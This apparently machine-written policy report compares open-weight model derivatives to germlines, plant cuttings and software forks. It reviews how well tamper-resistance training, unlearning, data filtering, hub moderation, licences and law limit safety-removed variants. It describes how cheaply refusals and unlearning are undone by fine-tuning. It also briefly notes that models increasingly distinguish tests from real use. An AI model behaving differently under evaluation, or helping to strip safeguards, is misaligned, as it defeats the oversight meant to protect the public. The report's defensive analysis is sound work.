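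Plants can accumulate surprisingly few mutations even without an early germline. Genome sequencing shows that thale cress, a small weed, gains about 7 × 10⁻⁹ new mutations per base pair per generation, compared with about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ in people. A thale cress generation lasts only a couple of months, so a long-lived tree is a harder test. Researchers who sequenced two branches of a 234-year-old oak in Switzerland confirmed just 17 single-letter differences between them, though their method would have missed mutations present in only a few cells. Howe and colleagues still describe plants as having higher mutation rates per generation than species with an early germline, but note that some groups seem to have ways of avoiding this.

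These organisms limit the damage in several ways:

- **Walls.** Plant cells have rigid walls and cannot move around the body, so a selfish lineage mostly stays where it arose. Aktipis became interested in cancer partly because of crested cacti, which survive with growths that look like tumours.
- **Slow division.** Signals from other cells can control how often a plant cell divides. According to *Do plants have a segregated germline?*, slower division reduces both copying errors and mutations from DNA damage.
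- **Protected lineages.** In the group of fungi that includes most mushrooms, the cell lineages that form spores have lower mutation rates than the surrounding tissue. Rivas-Santisteban and Poyatos report that this protection begins before the mushroom itself forms.
- **Selection among cells.** Corals appear to renew their stem cells throughout life, with some cell lineages doing better than others. This could remove harmful mutations before they reach the sperm, but it could also favour selfish ones.
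- **Single-cell stages.** The freshwater animal *Hydra* often reproduces by growing a bud, which can contain a mixture of cell lineages. It occasionally reproduces sexually as well, and an offspring that grows from one egg starts with genetically uniform cells.

Models have a close counterpart to the single-cell stage, because a derivative's maker publishes one set of weights and every copy in use contains the same changes. In *Hydra*, this kind of uniformity puts a selfish mutation at a disadvantage. A harmful change makes a derivative less successful only if people test for it and object to it. Their tests may never reveal a hidden trigger, and people who want a variant with its safeguards removed choose it because of that change.

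Plant cell walls are perhaps a more useful example. They make it harder for a mutant lineage to spread through the plant, though they don't prevent mutations or stop them from being inherited. An open germline can therefore be tolerable if something else limits how far harmful changes spread.

### Rival explanations of sequestration

Most multicellular life does without an early germline, and the reason some animals have one affects how much we can learn about AI from the comparison. Buss's explanation, conflict between cells, is relevant wherever AI systems form a group with a common fate. The other explanations have less to do with released weights.

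| Explanation | Benefit of setting the germline apart early | Relevance to released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict between cells | Selfish somatic lineages cannot enter the next generation | Strongest for teams of agents that succeed or fail together |
| Protection from mutation | Germ cells divide less and avoid damaging work | Limited, since people can restart from the original file |
| Mitochondrial quality | Eggs contain fewer copying errors in mitochondrial DNA | No clear counterpart |
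| Freedom in development | Somatic cells can specialise without staying able to form germ cells | Little, since a specialised model can still be a parent |

The "dirty work" hypothesis is one version of the idea that a germline is protected from mutation. It holds that many of a body's tasks involve chemistry that damages DNA, so it helps if cells that don't pass their DNA to offspring perform them. Radzvilavicius and colleagues object that testes protect DNA poorly because they are also very active and produce sperm throughout life. The researchers therefore focus on eggs, which many animals set aside early in an inactive state.

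Division of labour is a good reason to have a soma. In some green algae, a cell cannot swim and divide at the same time for long, and a colony may sink if all its cells divide at once. Species with separate swimming and reproductive cells avoid this problem. But plants have many specialised tissues and still form their germ cells late, so division of labour doesn't explain why a germline would be set aside early. Howe and colleagues suggest that development may also become more flexible when cells no longer have to keep the ability to turn into many different types.

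Greater complexity also did not favor a separate germline in Radzvilavicius and colleagues' mitochondrial model, where adding tissues to the simulated organism made an early germline harder to evolve. They suggest that animals began to set their germlines apart when active predators appeared about 500 million years ago, because an active life wore out tissues faster and led to more copying errors in mitochondrial DNA. If they are right, animals did not need a closed germline to become complex, and the success of animal bodies is weak evidence that AI systems need one to cooperate.

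Even the Weismann barrier between soma and germline is in dispute. In *How Does Germline Regenerate?*, MacCord asks whether it exists and whether somatic cells can replace lost germ cells. Experiments on sea urchins and nematodes show that some animals cannot replace them, but this may be true of fewer animals than textbooks suggest.

### Cell lines that outlived their bodies

A few somatic lineages have outlived the animals in which they arose. The transmissible cancer of dogs spreads mainly through mating and is thousands of years old. Tasmanian devils pass tumours to each other by biting, and several kinds of clam and other shellfish also have transmissible cancers. Rainey regards these lineages as new evolving populations because they accumulate mutations and undergo natural selection over many generations.

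Transmissible cancers are not part of the germline under Rivas-Santisteban and Poyatos' definition. A dog tumour can infect another dog, but its DNA does not enter that dog's eggs or sperm, and the tumour cannot grow into a dog. But a derivative is a complete model. It can usually do most of what its parent did, and people can make further models from it in the same way.

The HeLa cell line also resembles altered models in that people keep it going. In 1951, doctors in Baltimore took cells from Henrietta Lacks's cervical tumour without asking permission. She died that year, but laboratories around the world still grow the cells. They survive because researchers feed them, divide the cultures and send samples to colleagues. HeLa cells have also contaminated many other cultures, so some scientists unknowingly published results about the wrong kind of cell.

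Safety-removed variants persist in much the same way. Redistributors keep copying them, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on open-weight models, notes that nobody can recall a released model. But HeLa cells have lost almost everything that made them part of a person, while a variant may have lost only its refusals.

Escaped lineages do not always remain harmful. Rainey describes experiments in which mutant microbes that exploited simple groups of cells came to seed new groups, much as a germline does. Something comparable would happen in AI if a developer based its next release on an outsider's fine-tune. The outsider's changes would then pass into the main line of descent.

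### Germline, cutting, escaped cell line or software fork

Plant cuttings are a closer match to released weights than either an animal germline or an escaped tumour. A gardener can cut a shoot from a tree and root it or graft it onto another plant. The new growth will carry any mutations the shoot had acquired, and the original tree is otherwise unaffected. The navel orange came from a mutation on a tree in Brazil, and because the fruit has no seeds, growers have propagated it by grafting ever since. Almost any shoot can start a new lineage, as almost any copy of a model can, and in both cases people decide which ones to propagate. But gardeners depend largely on chance mutations, and they have no equivalent to merging several models by averaging their weights.

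A model derivative can also be compared to a software fork, which is a copy of a program's source code that someone develops separately from the original. Programmers change forks deliberately, they can often combine changes from several versions, and the original code stays available. The table compares all four possibilities with a model derivative.

| Comparison | What the descendant is | Effect on the original | Where changes come from | Can people see what a change does? |
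|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open animal germline | A complete animal | The parent's own eggs or sperm carry the changes | Chance | Often not |
| Plant cutting | A complete plant | Little or none | Mostly chance, followed by a grower's choice | Often not |
| Escaped cell line | Cells that cannot form a body | It may die while the line survives | Chance, followed by selection | Often not |
| Software fork | A complete program | None | A programmer's decisions | Usually, by comparing the code |
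| Model derivative | A complete model | None | Training towards a chosen result, with side effects | Often not |

A software fork is the best comparison overall. It accounts for exact copies, deliberate changes, an untouched original and the lack of a shared body. It also makes clear that people are responsible for the copying. The germline comparison is still useful for the narrower question of where a fault would reach the largest number of later models. It would do so from the base models that developers release and the few fine-tunes that many other people build on.

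The fork comparison fails because models are harder to inspect than software. A programmer can compare two versions of a program line by line, and can often copy a repair from one to the other. Comparing two models yields billions of small numerical differences, and nobody can reliably tell from them whether the derivative has lost its refusals or gained a hidden trigger. In this respect derivatives are more like plant cuttings, which can look healthy and still carry a virus into every plant grown from them. Nurseries therefore test parent stock before propagating it.

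## Safeguards put into the weights before release

Developers can't stop people from altering a model's weights after release, but beforehand they can try to make harmful alterations take too much work, or achieve too little, to be worthwhile. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make them harder to remove.

The need for such defences has grown with the models' abilities. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A developer can publish open weights with filters like those of closed models, but anyone who runs the model can leave the filters out, so a lasting safeguard has to be part of the weights.

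### Replicators designed not to evolve

Nanotechnology researchers did theoretical work on a similar problem decades ago. They imagined tiny machines that could build copies of themselves, and worried that copying errors would let the machines evolve out of control. Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines*, published in 2000 after a workshop that included the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, recommend encrypting each machine's blueprint so that any copying error would scramble it. The idea dates back at least to the newsgroup post *Re: Hardware Error Checking* (Schneider, 1991), which recommended an encoding method to protect against mutations. That method seems to have come from Ralph Merkle, who also took part in the workshop.

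With a suitable cipher, changing one digit of the encrypted blueprint would garble a whole block of instructions, and the resulting machine would not work. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe a simpler protection called a checksum, a number calculated from the blueprint. A machine that got the wrong number would stop building. Either measure would remove variation, one of Lewontin's three conditions, so the machines could multiply without evolving. Freitas and Merkle also quote Drexler's view that self-copying machines could not evolve unless engineers deliberately designed them to, and that this would itself be difficult.

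Neither checksums nor encryption suits open-weight models. A person who alters a model also chooses the software that runs it, and can pick a program that ignores the checksum, whereas a nanomachine would check its own blueprint. Ordinary software has to decrypt encrypted weights before using them, and the user can then copy them. Homomorphic encryption avoids this by calculating directly with encrypted numbers, so a developer could publish an encrypted model and remain the only one able to encrypt requests for it. But Casper and colleagues report that current systems can handle only models with tens of millions of weights. Users would also depend on the developer for every request, so the model would hardly be open.

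Neural networks also lack the fragility that these designs require. Freitas and Merkle explain in their book that organisms tolerate small changes because they evolved through a long series of them, while an engineer's design contains precise parts that break easily. The argument seems to apply to neural networks too, because training also consists of many small changes, and the model has to keep working as they accumulate. Quantization rounds almost every weight, and the model usually still works. The short programs that Hintze used as genomes were closer to the nanotechnologists' ideal, since almost any change broke them.

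A model that broke at the slightest change would be useless to people who wanted to adapt it to medicine or a neglected language, so developers need safeguards that make it fail only when it is altered for harmful purposes. Even these would leave other routes open, such as distillation, which passes on a model's behaviour without its weights. Freitas and Merkle relay a warning about a comparable process, in which a robot arm with a construction fault might build more arms with the same fault although the blueprint had not changed.

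### Removing a refusal or adding an ability

If a model learned something dangerous in pretraining and was later trained to refuse, someone who wants harmful help from it only has to remove the refusal. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research which found that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, and that a little more fine-tuning revives them. If the model never learned the subject, removing the refusal produces a model that complies but lacks the knowledge. The person then has to train it on the subject, which takes suitable data as well as computing power.

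Some harmful requests require no special knowledge. A model that can write a polite letter can also write a threatening one, so its refusal is the only barrier. The table shows which of the two tasks each safeguard is meant to make harder.

| Safeguard | What it does | Removing a refusal | Adding a missing ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline harmful requests | Little protection | No protection |
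| Tamper-resistance training | Prepares the model for simulated attacks on its weights | Meant to make this slower | Meant to slow the return of suppressed knowledge |
| Unlearning | Suppresses knowledge that the model has already learned | Leaves less for the refusal to hide | Little protection, because the knowledge tends to return quickly |
| Data filtering | Keeps the model from learning the subject | Leaves less for the refusal to hide | The best protection so far, for whole fields of knowledge |

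### Training against simulated attacks

Ordinary safety training adjusts a model according to how it behaves now. Tamper-resistance training also takes account of how it would behave after an attack. In a typical version, the training program makes a temporary copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy for harm, and measures how harmful it has become. The program then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. In outline, it looks for the weights that minimise

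loss on ordinary tasks + λ × harmfulness after the simulated attack

where λ is a number that the developer chooses.

Suppose two versions of a model are equally safe before an attack. Version A has a loss of 2.0 on ordinary tasks and a harmfulness of 0.8 after the attack, while version B has a loss of 2.1 and a harmfulness of 0.3. Training that minimises the loss plus λ times the harmfulness would produce B if λ = 1, because the totals are 2.8 for A and 2.4 for B. If λ = 0.1, the totals are 2.08 and 2.13, so it would produce A. A developer who wants more resistance to attack may therefore have to accept a less capable model.

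The simulated attacks also have to be short, because including a 100-step attack in every round of training multiplies the computing needed by roughly a hundred. A real attacker can continue for longer, use different data or change the weights by another method. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers have trained each of these defences against only a narrow class of attacks.

The designers of a defence often report that it withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but according to Casper and colleagues, even the best defences of the same kinds last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. Part of the difference may come from the units, since a training step usually processes a batch of examples. At 16 examples per step, 300 steps would use 4,800 examples. But outside testers have also broken methods designed specifically to resist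 tampering, and the methods that last longer tend to damage the model's fluency and general knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues left one prominent method of this type out of their comparison because it needed a lot of computation and was hard to get working. Earlier tests had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model worse at unrelated tasks. Casper and colleagues suggest simulating a wider range of attacks, training for much longer, or starting during pretraining. They also acknowledge that defences added after pretraining may never be able to make some kinds of knowledge inaccessible.

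### Unlearning

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights. Unlearning is meant to erase that knowledge or make it unusable. Circuit breaking, one of the strongest methods, trains adapters at several layers to keep the model's internal activity unchanged on harmless text and to make its activity on dangerous text unrelated to what it was before.

Suppose a dangerous passage originally produced activity of (1, 0) in two units. If the adapters change this to (0, 1), the new pattern is at right angles to the old one, and later layers no longer receive the signal they learned to use. Researchers sometimes add latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity in ways that encourage harmful output and trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance.

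O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking suppressed knowledge related to biological weapons about as well as filtering did, as long as nobody changed the weights. But the protection quickly failed when they fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking probably scrambles the model's access to the knowledge without removing it, so small corrections can restore access. People who fine-tune such a model for a harmless purpose could therefore undo its unlearning by accident, as they can with refusals. Casper and colleagues report that attackers have consistently undone the leading unlearning methods within dozens of training steps.

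Another approach is to teach the model falsehoods about a dangerous subject. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite biology papers in two ways, one with errors that a non-expert would not notice and one with drastic changes. They mixed the false versions into the last phase of training. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and fine-tuning filtered models on the false papers often raised their scores on the test of dangerous knowledge. The researchers suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess the answers. The language model had also rewritten each paper separately, so the errors probably did not form a coherent set of false beliefs.

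### Leaving material out of pretraining

Filtering removes texts on a dangerous subject from the pretraining data, so there is no knowledge to suppress later. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch with different filters, each on 550 billion tokens.

The researchers chose to filter biology related to biological weapons out of the pretraining data. A program searched every document for terms that a language model had collected from about 24,000 texts on the subject. About 92% of the documents contained too few of these terms to raise concern, and the strictest filter discarded the rest.

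A gentler filter sent the flagged documents to a second program, which checked whether they were about the subject. The researchers used this filter only in the last phase of training, which contained more specialised text. It discarded 5.0% of the documents in that phase, while the list of terms alone would have discarded 9.4%, so the second program kept nearly half of the documents the list had flagged. A crude filter can therefore discard a lot of harmless science. A two-stage filter adds less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

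O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a public test of biological knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers removed questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a version that scores each answer separately, by the probability the model assigns to it. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology.

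Next, the researchers tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the models protected by other methods. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not improve the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subject.

These results are much better than those for tamper-resistance training or unlearning, but they do not show that the barrier is permanent. The attack used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training, and the tests stopped at 10,000 steps. The models were small, had no chat training, and were less capable than the best models of their size. Larger models can learn more from each example, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether such models would need stricter filtering.

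Filtering also works only for some kinds of harm. Casper and colleagues conclude that it can build lasting safeguards against knowledge of a whole field of science or engineering, but not against knowledge of narrow scientific topics or simpler tendencies, such as writing toxic text or complying with harmful requests. Filtering was ineffective in one test on OpenAI's gpt-oss, perhaps because of the details of the method. Computer security is a particularly hard case because defending a system requires much of the same knowledge as attacking it. A model might also work out something dangerous from harmless texts that the filter kept.

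Outsiders can do little to check what a developer has filtered. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering, but none had said exactly what they removed, how they removed it or how well it worked. In principle, a developer could use cryptography to prove that certain data played no part in training, without revealing the rest. Casper and colleagues say that such proofs would currently take far too much computation for a model trained on trillions of tokens.

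### Facts supplied when the model is used

A model that never learned a subject can still use information about it in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of 1,000 biology papers, and tested models with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models performed well when they had the summary. Circuit breaking largely prevented models from doing so, even when the summary contained the answer, so filtering and circuit breaking complement each other. Combining them also gave better protection against some other attacks. But none of the defences held when a model was fine-tuned and then given the summaries with the questions.

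How much this matters depends on how much the model adds to what a person could do alone. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can give a model the right paper can also read it, so the model may offer little extra help. Their argument is most convincing when a single document contains the whole answer. A difficult project requires someone to find many documents, judge which are reliable and combine them. Human experts search their own field better than other people do, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models. If so, a model without expertise in a field would remain less dangerous than one with it, even with a search tool. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

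The same weakness could be useful in a closed model. A company could filter dangerous biology out of the training data, then give trusted researchers access to a database that contains it. Users of an open-weight model can connect it to any database.

### Worst-case tests before release

Testing a model as released reveals little about what other people could turn it into. A developer can find out more by attacking its own model first:

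1. Remove the refusals, so that the test measures what the model can do and not what it is willing to do.
2. Train the model further on the dangerous subject, and provide any tools that a capable attacker would have.
3. Test the altered model's dangerous abilities.
4. Compare it with models that people can already download, altered in the same way.

Suppose a model scores 20% on a test of a dangerous skill as released, 50% without its refusals, and 60% after further training. The released model's score is 40 points below what attackers could reach by modifying it. Removing refusals accounts for 30 of those points, and teaching the model something new accounts for only 10. If the best model already available reaches 57% after the same treatment, releasing the new one adds 3 points to what attackers can achieve. Whether the developer should judge the release by the 60% or by the 3 points is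 partly a question of policy. If developers compare each model only with those already available, a series of small increases could add up to a large one.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it for harm as a worst-case test, and published a separate paper about this in 2025. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test. They examined the documentation of the most downloaded model family from each of ten organisations, as of October 2025. Six mentioned some form of safety-related data selection, though in some cases this meant choosing examples for later training rather than filtering the pretraining data. None mentioned tamper-resistance training. Developers may have done more than they reported, but worst-case tests were still uncommon in mid-2026.

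Other companies can run similar tests once a model is public. In 2026, for example, Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed. The tests showed how completely the model complied with harmful requests, which corresponds to the first step, but not how much more dangerous further training could make it. A test after release can mainly warn people and inform decisions about the next model.

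A worst-case test can also underestimate the worst case. Its result depends on the settings, the data and the skill of the people running it, and attackers can keep trying for years with better methods. They can also merge, prune or quantize the model, which researchers have rarely tried against tamper-resistant models. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test may miss dangerous abilities. Training the model on the dangerous task may help reveal abilities it does not show when asked, but it gives no guarantee.

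### How much an attack costs, and who pays

O'Brien and colleagues' longest attacks took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, which would cost about $100 at $3 per processor-hour. The filtered models still resisted these attacks, so restoring the filtered knowledge would cost more, but nobody knows how much more. Casper and colleagues warn that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, depending on the model and the method. They doubt that resistance on this scale would be a serious barrier to misuse.

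Data may be harder to obtain than computing power. Teaching a model a missing subject requires a large collection of accurate texts, and someone who does not know the subject will struggle to judge their accuracy. Removing a refusal requires no such collection. This is another reason to expect filtering to deter more people than refusal training, though Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle the data would be.

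Publishing an altered copy spreads the cost of making it. If an attack costs $10,000 and 10,000 people download the result, the cost is $1 per download. So a safeguard that stops 99% of would-be attackers may do little to limit the supply of altered copies if one of the remaining 1% publishes the result. It does more against people who would keep their altered models private, because each of them must pay the full cost. Similarly, once someone has collected and published texts that restore a missing ability, others can use them on the next filtered model.

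Casper and colleagues still think several imperfect safeguards together can reduce the risk substantially. But companies have little incentive to develop them, because the work is difficult and enough effort will defeat any defence. They also think some future models might enable serious misuse if released openly, whatever safeguards their weights contain, and that keeping other models closed could hold back research or concentrate power in a few companies.

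## Limits on copying and altering after release: hubs, licences, law and closed weights

Nobody can recall released weights, but hubs, developers and governments can still influence what people do with them. They can try to limit variation, so that fewer altered copies exist, or spread, so that existing copies are harder to find. Some measures do little to limit either and mainly establish who is to blame if someone causes harm. The table also includes two decisions developers must make before release.

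| Measure | Who acts | Main effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting models from a hub | The hub | Limits spread | Copies survive elsewhere, and people can upload them again |
| Gated downloads | Usually the uploader | Limits spread slightly | Anyone admitted can share an ungated copy |
| Licence terms | The developer | Assigns blame | Enforcement is rare, and many licences allow any use |
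| Legal duties for people who modify models | Governments | Assigns blame | The thresholds exclude almost every derivative |
| Penalties for harmful use | Police and courts | Assigns blame and may deter | Private use is hard to detect |
| Delayed release | The developer | Postpones variation and spread | Someone else may publish a similar model first |
| Closed weights | The developer | Limits variation and spread | Leaks, imitation and rival open models |

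### What Hugging Face prohibits

Hugging Face's content policy bans material "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", according to the archived copy in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. It also bans content that attempts to generate malicious code. The company can delete material and suspend or close accounts. According to ConductAtlas, uploaders must also reduce the risk that others will use their models to make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material.

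The duty concerns what a model might do, while the ban on hacking material depends largely on what its maker designed it for. A model without refusals will help with a cyberattack if someone asks, but its maker may not have designed it for that.

The GLM-5.3 variant that Hugging Face removed in early October 2026 had "for offensive cyber" in its name. In November, Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another GLM-5.3 variant without those words in its name, and an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1. Hugging Face had also left up at least one model with an openly hostile description, whose makers said it had produced working ransomware and keyloggers (programs that secretly record typing) in their tests. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

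If the name made the difference, an uploader could satisfy the policy by renaming the file. Renaming helps less on the code-sharing site GitHub, which also considers how a project works, how its makers market it, and which sites it links to when applying its rules on synthetic media. But a rule based on purpose still allows a capable model with a neutral description, and people can use it for the same attacks.

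Hugging Face also has milder options. One is a "not for all audiences" tag, which shows visitors a warning before the page opens that they can dismiss with one click. Hugging Face says other users can propose the tag, but the model's authors must accept it.

The company has had more practice with taking down image models, with poor results. In 2025 the image-model hub Civitai, under pressure from payment processors, banned models that imitate real people. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

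Journalists later sent Hugging Face links to models for making sexual deepfakes, some of them of teenage celebrities. The company deleted only some of the models and did not ban the most prolific uploaders, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. A year later, a European watchdog tested nine leading image tools on the hub, and seven would undress a woman when plainly asked. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that only 3% of tools had any moderation. These findings suggest that Hugging Face's policy has not led to consistent enforcement, though they do not measure how well the company moderates language models.

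### Gated downloads

People must request access to a gated model before they can download it. Hugging Face's *Gated models* explains that gating is off unless the model's author turns it on. Applicants share their username and email address, and anything else the author asks for. Developers commonly use gating to give researchers access before a wider release.

Gating lets the uploader decide who gets access, and someone who publishes a safety-removed variant has little reason to turn people away. The remaining GLM-5.3 variant from the October case is gated, but users only have to accept some conditions. An email address is also weak evidence of identity.

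A base model's developer may screen applicants more carefully, but one person can defeat the screening by sharing the weights. In early 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for it. Within about a week, someone had posted a link on a public forum that let anyone download the weights. Meta then sent copyright notices to GitHub and Hugging Face, but the files continued to circulate.

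### Nvidia's plan to buy the hub

On 3 September, Nvidia's chief executive announced that the chipmaker had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion (Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). Hugging Face then had more than 3 million models and 18 million users. The deal has not closed, although Stokel-Walker's article refers to it as if it had. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that it still needed clearance from regulators. The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*.

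Huang promises that the hub will accept models from every developer and will not require anyone to use Nvidia's chips. Those promises are about competition and don't settle which altered models the hub should delete. Nvidia profits when people run anyone's models on its chips, so it has a commercial reason to keep the collection large.

Whoever owns Hugging Face could do more than anyone else to limit the spread of safety-removed variants, because many of these variants seem to have no public copy elsewhere. The owner could remove most of the easy-to-find copies with one decision. The same power would let one company decide which lawful models most people can find.

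### What licences require

Meta's licences for recent Llama models set conditions on derivatives. Anyone who publishes one must include a copy of the licence, display the words "Built with Llama", and start the derivative's name with "Llama". Users must also follow a policy that bans uses such as creating malware or weapons. Since Llama 3.2, this policy has also banned deliberately removing the model's safety measures, so doing this breaks Meta's terms however the altered model is used. If someone breaks the terms, Meta can end their licence, and they must then delete the model.

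Despite these terms, Meta does not appear to have sued anyone for publishing a derivative with its safeguards removed. It would have to identify anonymous uploaders, possibly in many countries, and prove that their models came from Llama. Ancestry tests could help with the proof, but it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights, since a training program, not a person, sets the numbers. If copyright does not apply, Meta would have to rely on the licence as a contract, which is harder to enforce against someone who never agreed to it. If an uploader relabels a derivative with a permissive licence, people who download it may not know that Meta's terms exist. Suing hobbyists could also drive away the people who make a model family popular.

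A hub can enforce a licence more easily than a court can. In one case, a co-founder of Hugging Face removed a model that imitated Xi Jinping singing. The stated reason was that making models for political purposes broke the terms of separate software underlying the model. But similar models of Joe Biden stayed up, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*, so the hub had applied the terms selectively.

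Many licences don't limit how a model is used. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0, which lets people alter a model for any purpose if they keep the required notices. Qwen accounted for more than two-thirds of new derivatives by early 2026, so even strict enforcement of Meta's terms would have affected only a minority of new derivatives.

### The European Union's one-third rule

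Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose AI model is roughly the organisation that develops it and puts it on the market. Providers must document the model, publish a summary of its training data, and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must also assess and reduce serious risks. Developers who publish weights under a free licence are exempt from some of the documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

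Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies another organisation's model usually becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Their documentation duties cover only the modification. If they cannot find out or estimate the original's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²³ calculations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original poses systemic risk.

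Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes about six calculations per weight for each token, so the total is

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³

and the threshold is a third of this, or 2.4 × 10²³. The table compares four changes with the threshold. For the merge, it counts the testing of candidates, at two calculations per weight for each token, although the Commission might not count testing as training.

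| Change to the model | Calculations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals in 10 minutes on one data-centre processor | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 1/1,000,000 |
| Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1/50,000 |
| Testing 1,000 merges on 1 million tokens each | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1/15,000 |
| Further training on 500 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10²² | 1/10 |

In the first row, the processor's assumed speed is 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second. At that speed, reaching the threshold would take about 167,000 processor-hours, or $500,000 at $3 an hour. Only a company or a well-funded laboratory is likely to spend that much to modify a small model.

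The rule makes sense if its aim is to identify who has built something substantially new, and the Commission expected few modifiers to meet it at first. But compute is a poor measure of danger, since the change that removes the refusals uses the least compute. The rule also applies to each modifier separately. If ten people in turn each train the model with 5% of its original compute, they add 50% in total, but probably none of them becomes a provider.

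Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This gives it considerable power over the developers of base models but almost none over the people who alter them. Separate rules for AI systems cover someone who builds a derivative into a product, such as a tool for screening job applicants, but usually not someone who only uploads altered weights.

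### The United States and China

The United States has no comparable federal rule for people who modify models. In 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, encouraged developers to release open weights. In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that Trump had told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation" of AI.

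California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. The total includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training, so the law could apply to someone who fine-tunes a very large open-weight model. However, its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which excludes nearly everyone who uploads derivatives.

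Other American laws punish harmful acts, such as breaking into a computer, whether or not someone uses an AI model. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Such laws can punish people who misuse a derivative, but its maker can usually keep distributing it.

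China regulates AI mainly when someone offers it to the public as a service. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require many providers to assess their services' safety and register with the authorities. Under a technical standard published in 2024, companies that build on someone else's base model were supposed to choose a registered one. But the 2023 rules exempt research and development that is not offered to the public in China. They restrict a Chinese chatbot's output much more than what a foreigner does with a Chinese model's weights.

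The Chinese government also promotes open-source AI. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* cites researchers who think China's embrace of open-weight models is narrowing the gap between its AI and America's. Neither country has much incentive to restrict open releases on its own, because its developers could lose users to the other's.

### Why one evaluation does not cover a family

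Regulators and developers mostly evaluate the model that a developer intends to release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) argues against relying on these evaluations, using the example of a base model that passes its safety evaluation. People then make derivatives by fine-tuning, merging or quantizing the model, or by connecting it to tools. Some derivatives would fail the evaluation that the base model passed, but nothing requires anyone to test them before use, and the developer may not know they exist.

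A large family can contain unsafe models even if most derivatives are safe. Suppose each derivative has a 1% chance of losing its refusals by accident, independently of the others. The chance that all 500 derivatives in a family keep their refusals is then 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. Deliberate removal makes an unsafe derivative even more likely. Toh and Jain cite a study that undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing.

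Most derivatives keep most of the base model's abilities, so an evaluation of those abilities remains informative. Toh and Jain therefore go too far when they conclude that an evaluation of the base model reveals little about its derivatives. A developer who attacks the model before release can also estimate what others could cheaply turn it into. Ordinary safety evaluations, which test whether a model refuses, are much less informative because refusals are the easiest part to remove. Toh and Jain also say that the difference between the evaluated model and those in use grows with each generation, but they do not measure this. Most recorded fine-tunes start directly from a base model, so few lineages have had many generations.

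### Tiered access

Toh and Jain propose that access to an AI system should depend on how dangerous it could be. They describe three tiers:

- Systems for learning have limited abilities. Anyone can use them anonymously, and developers can publish the weights.
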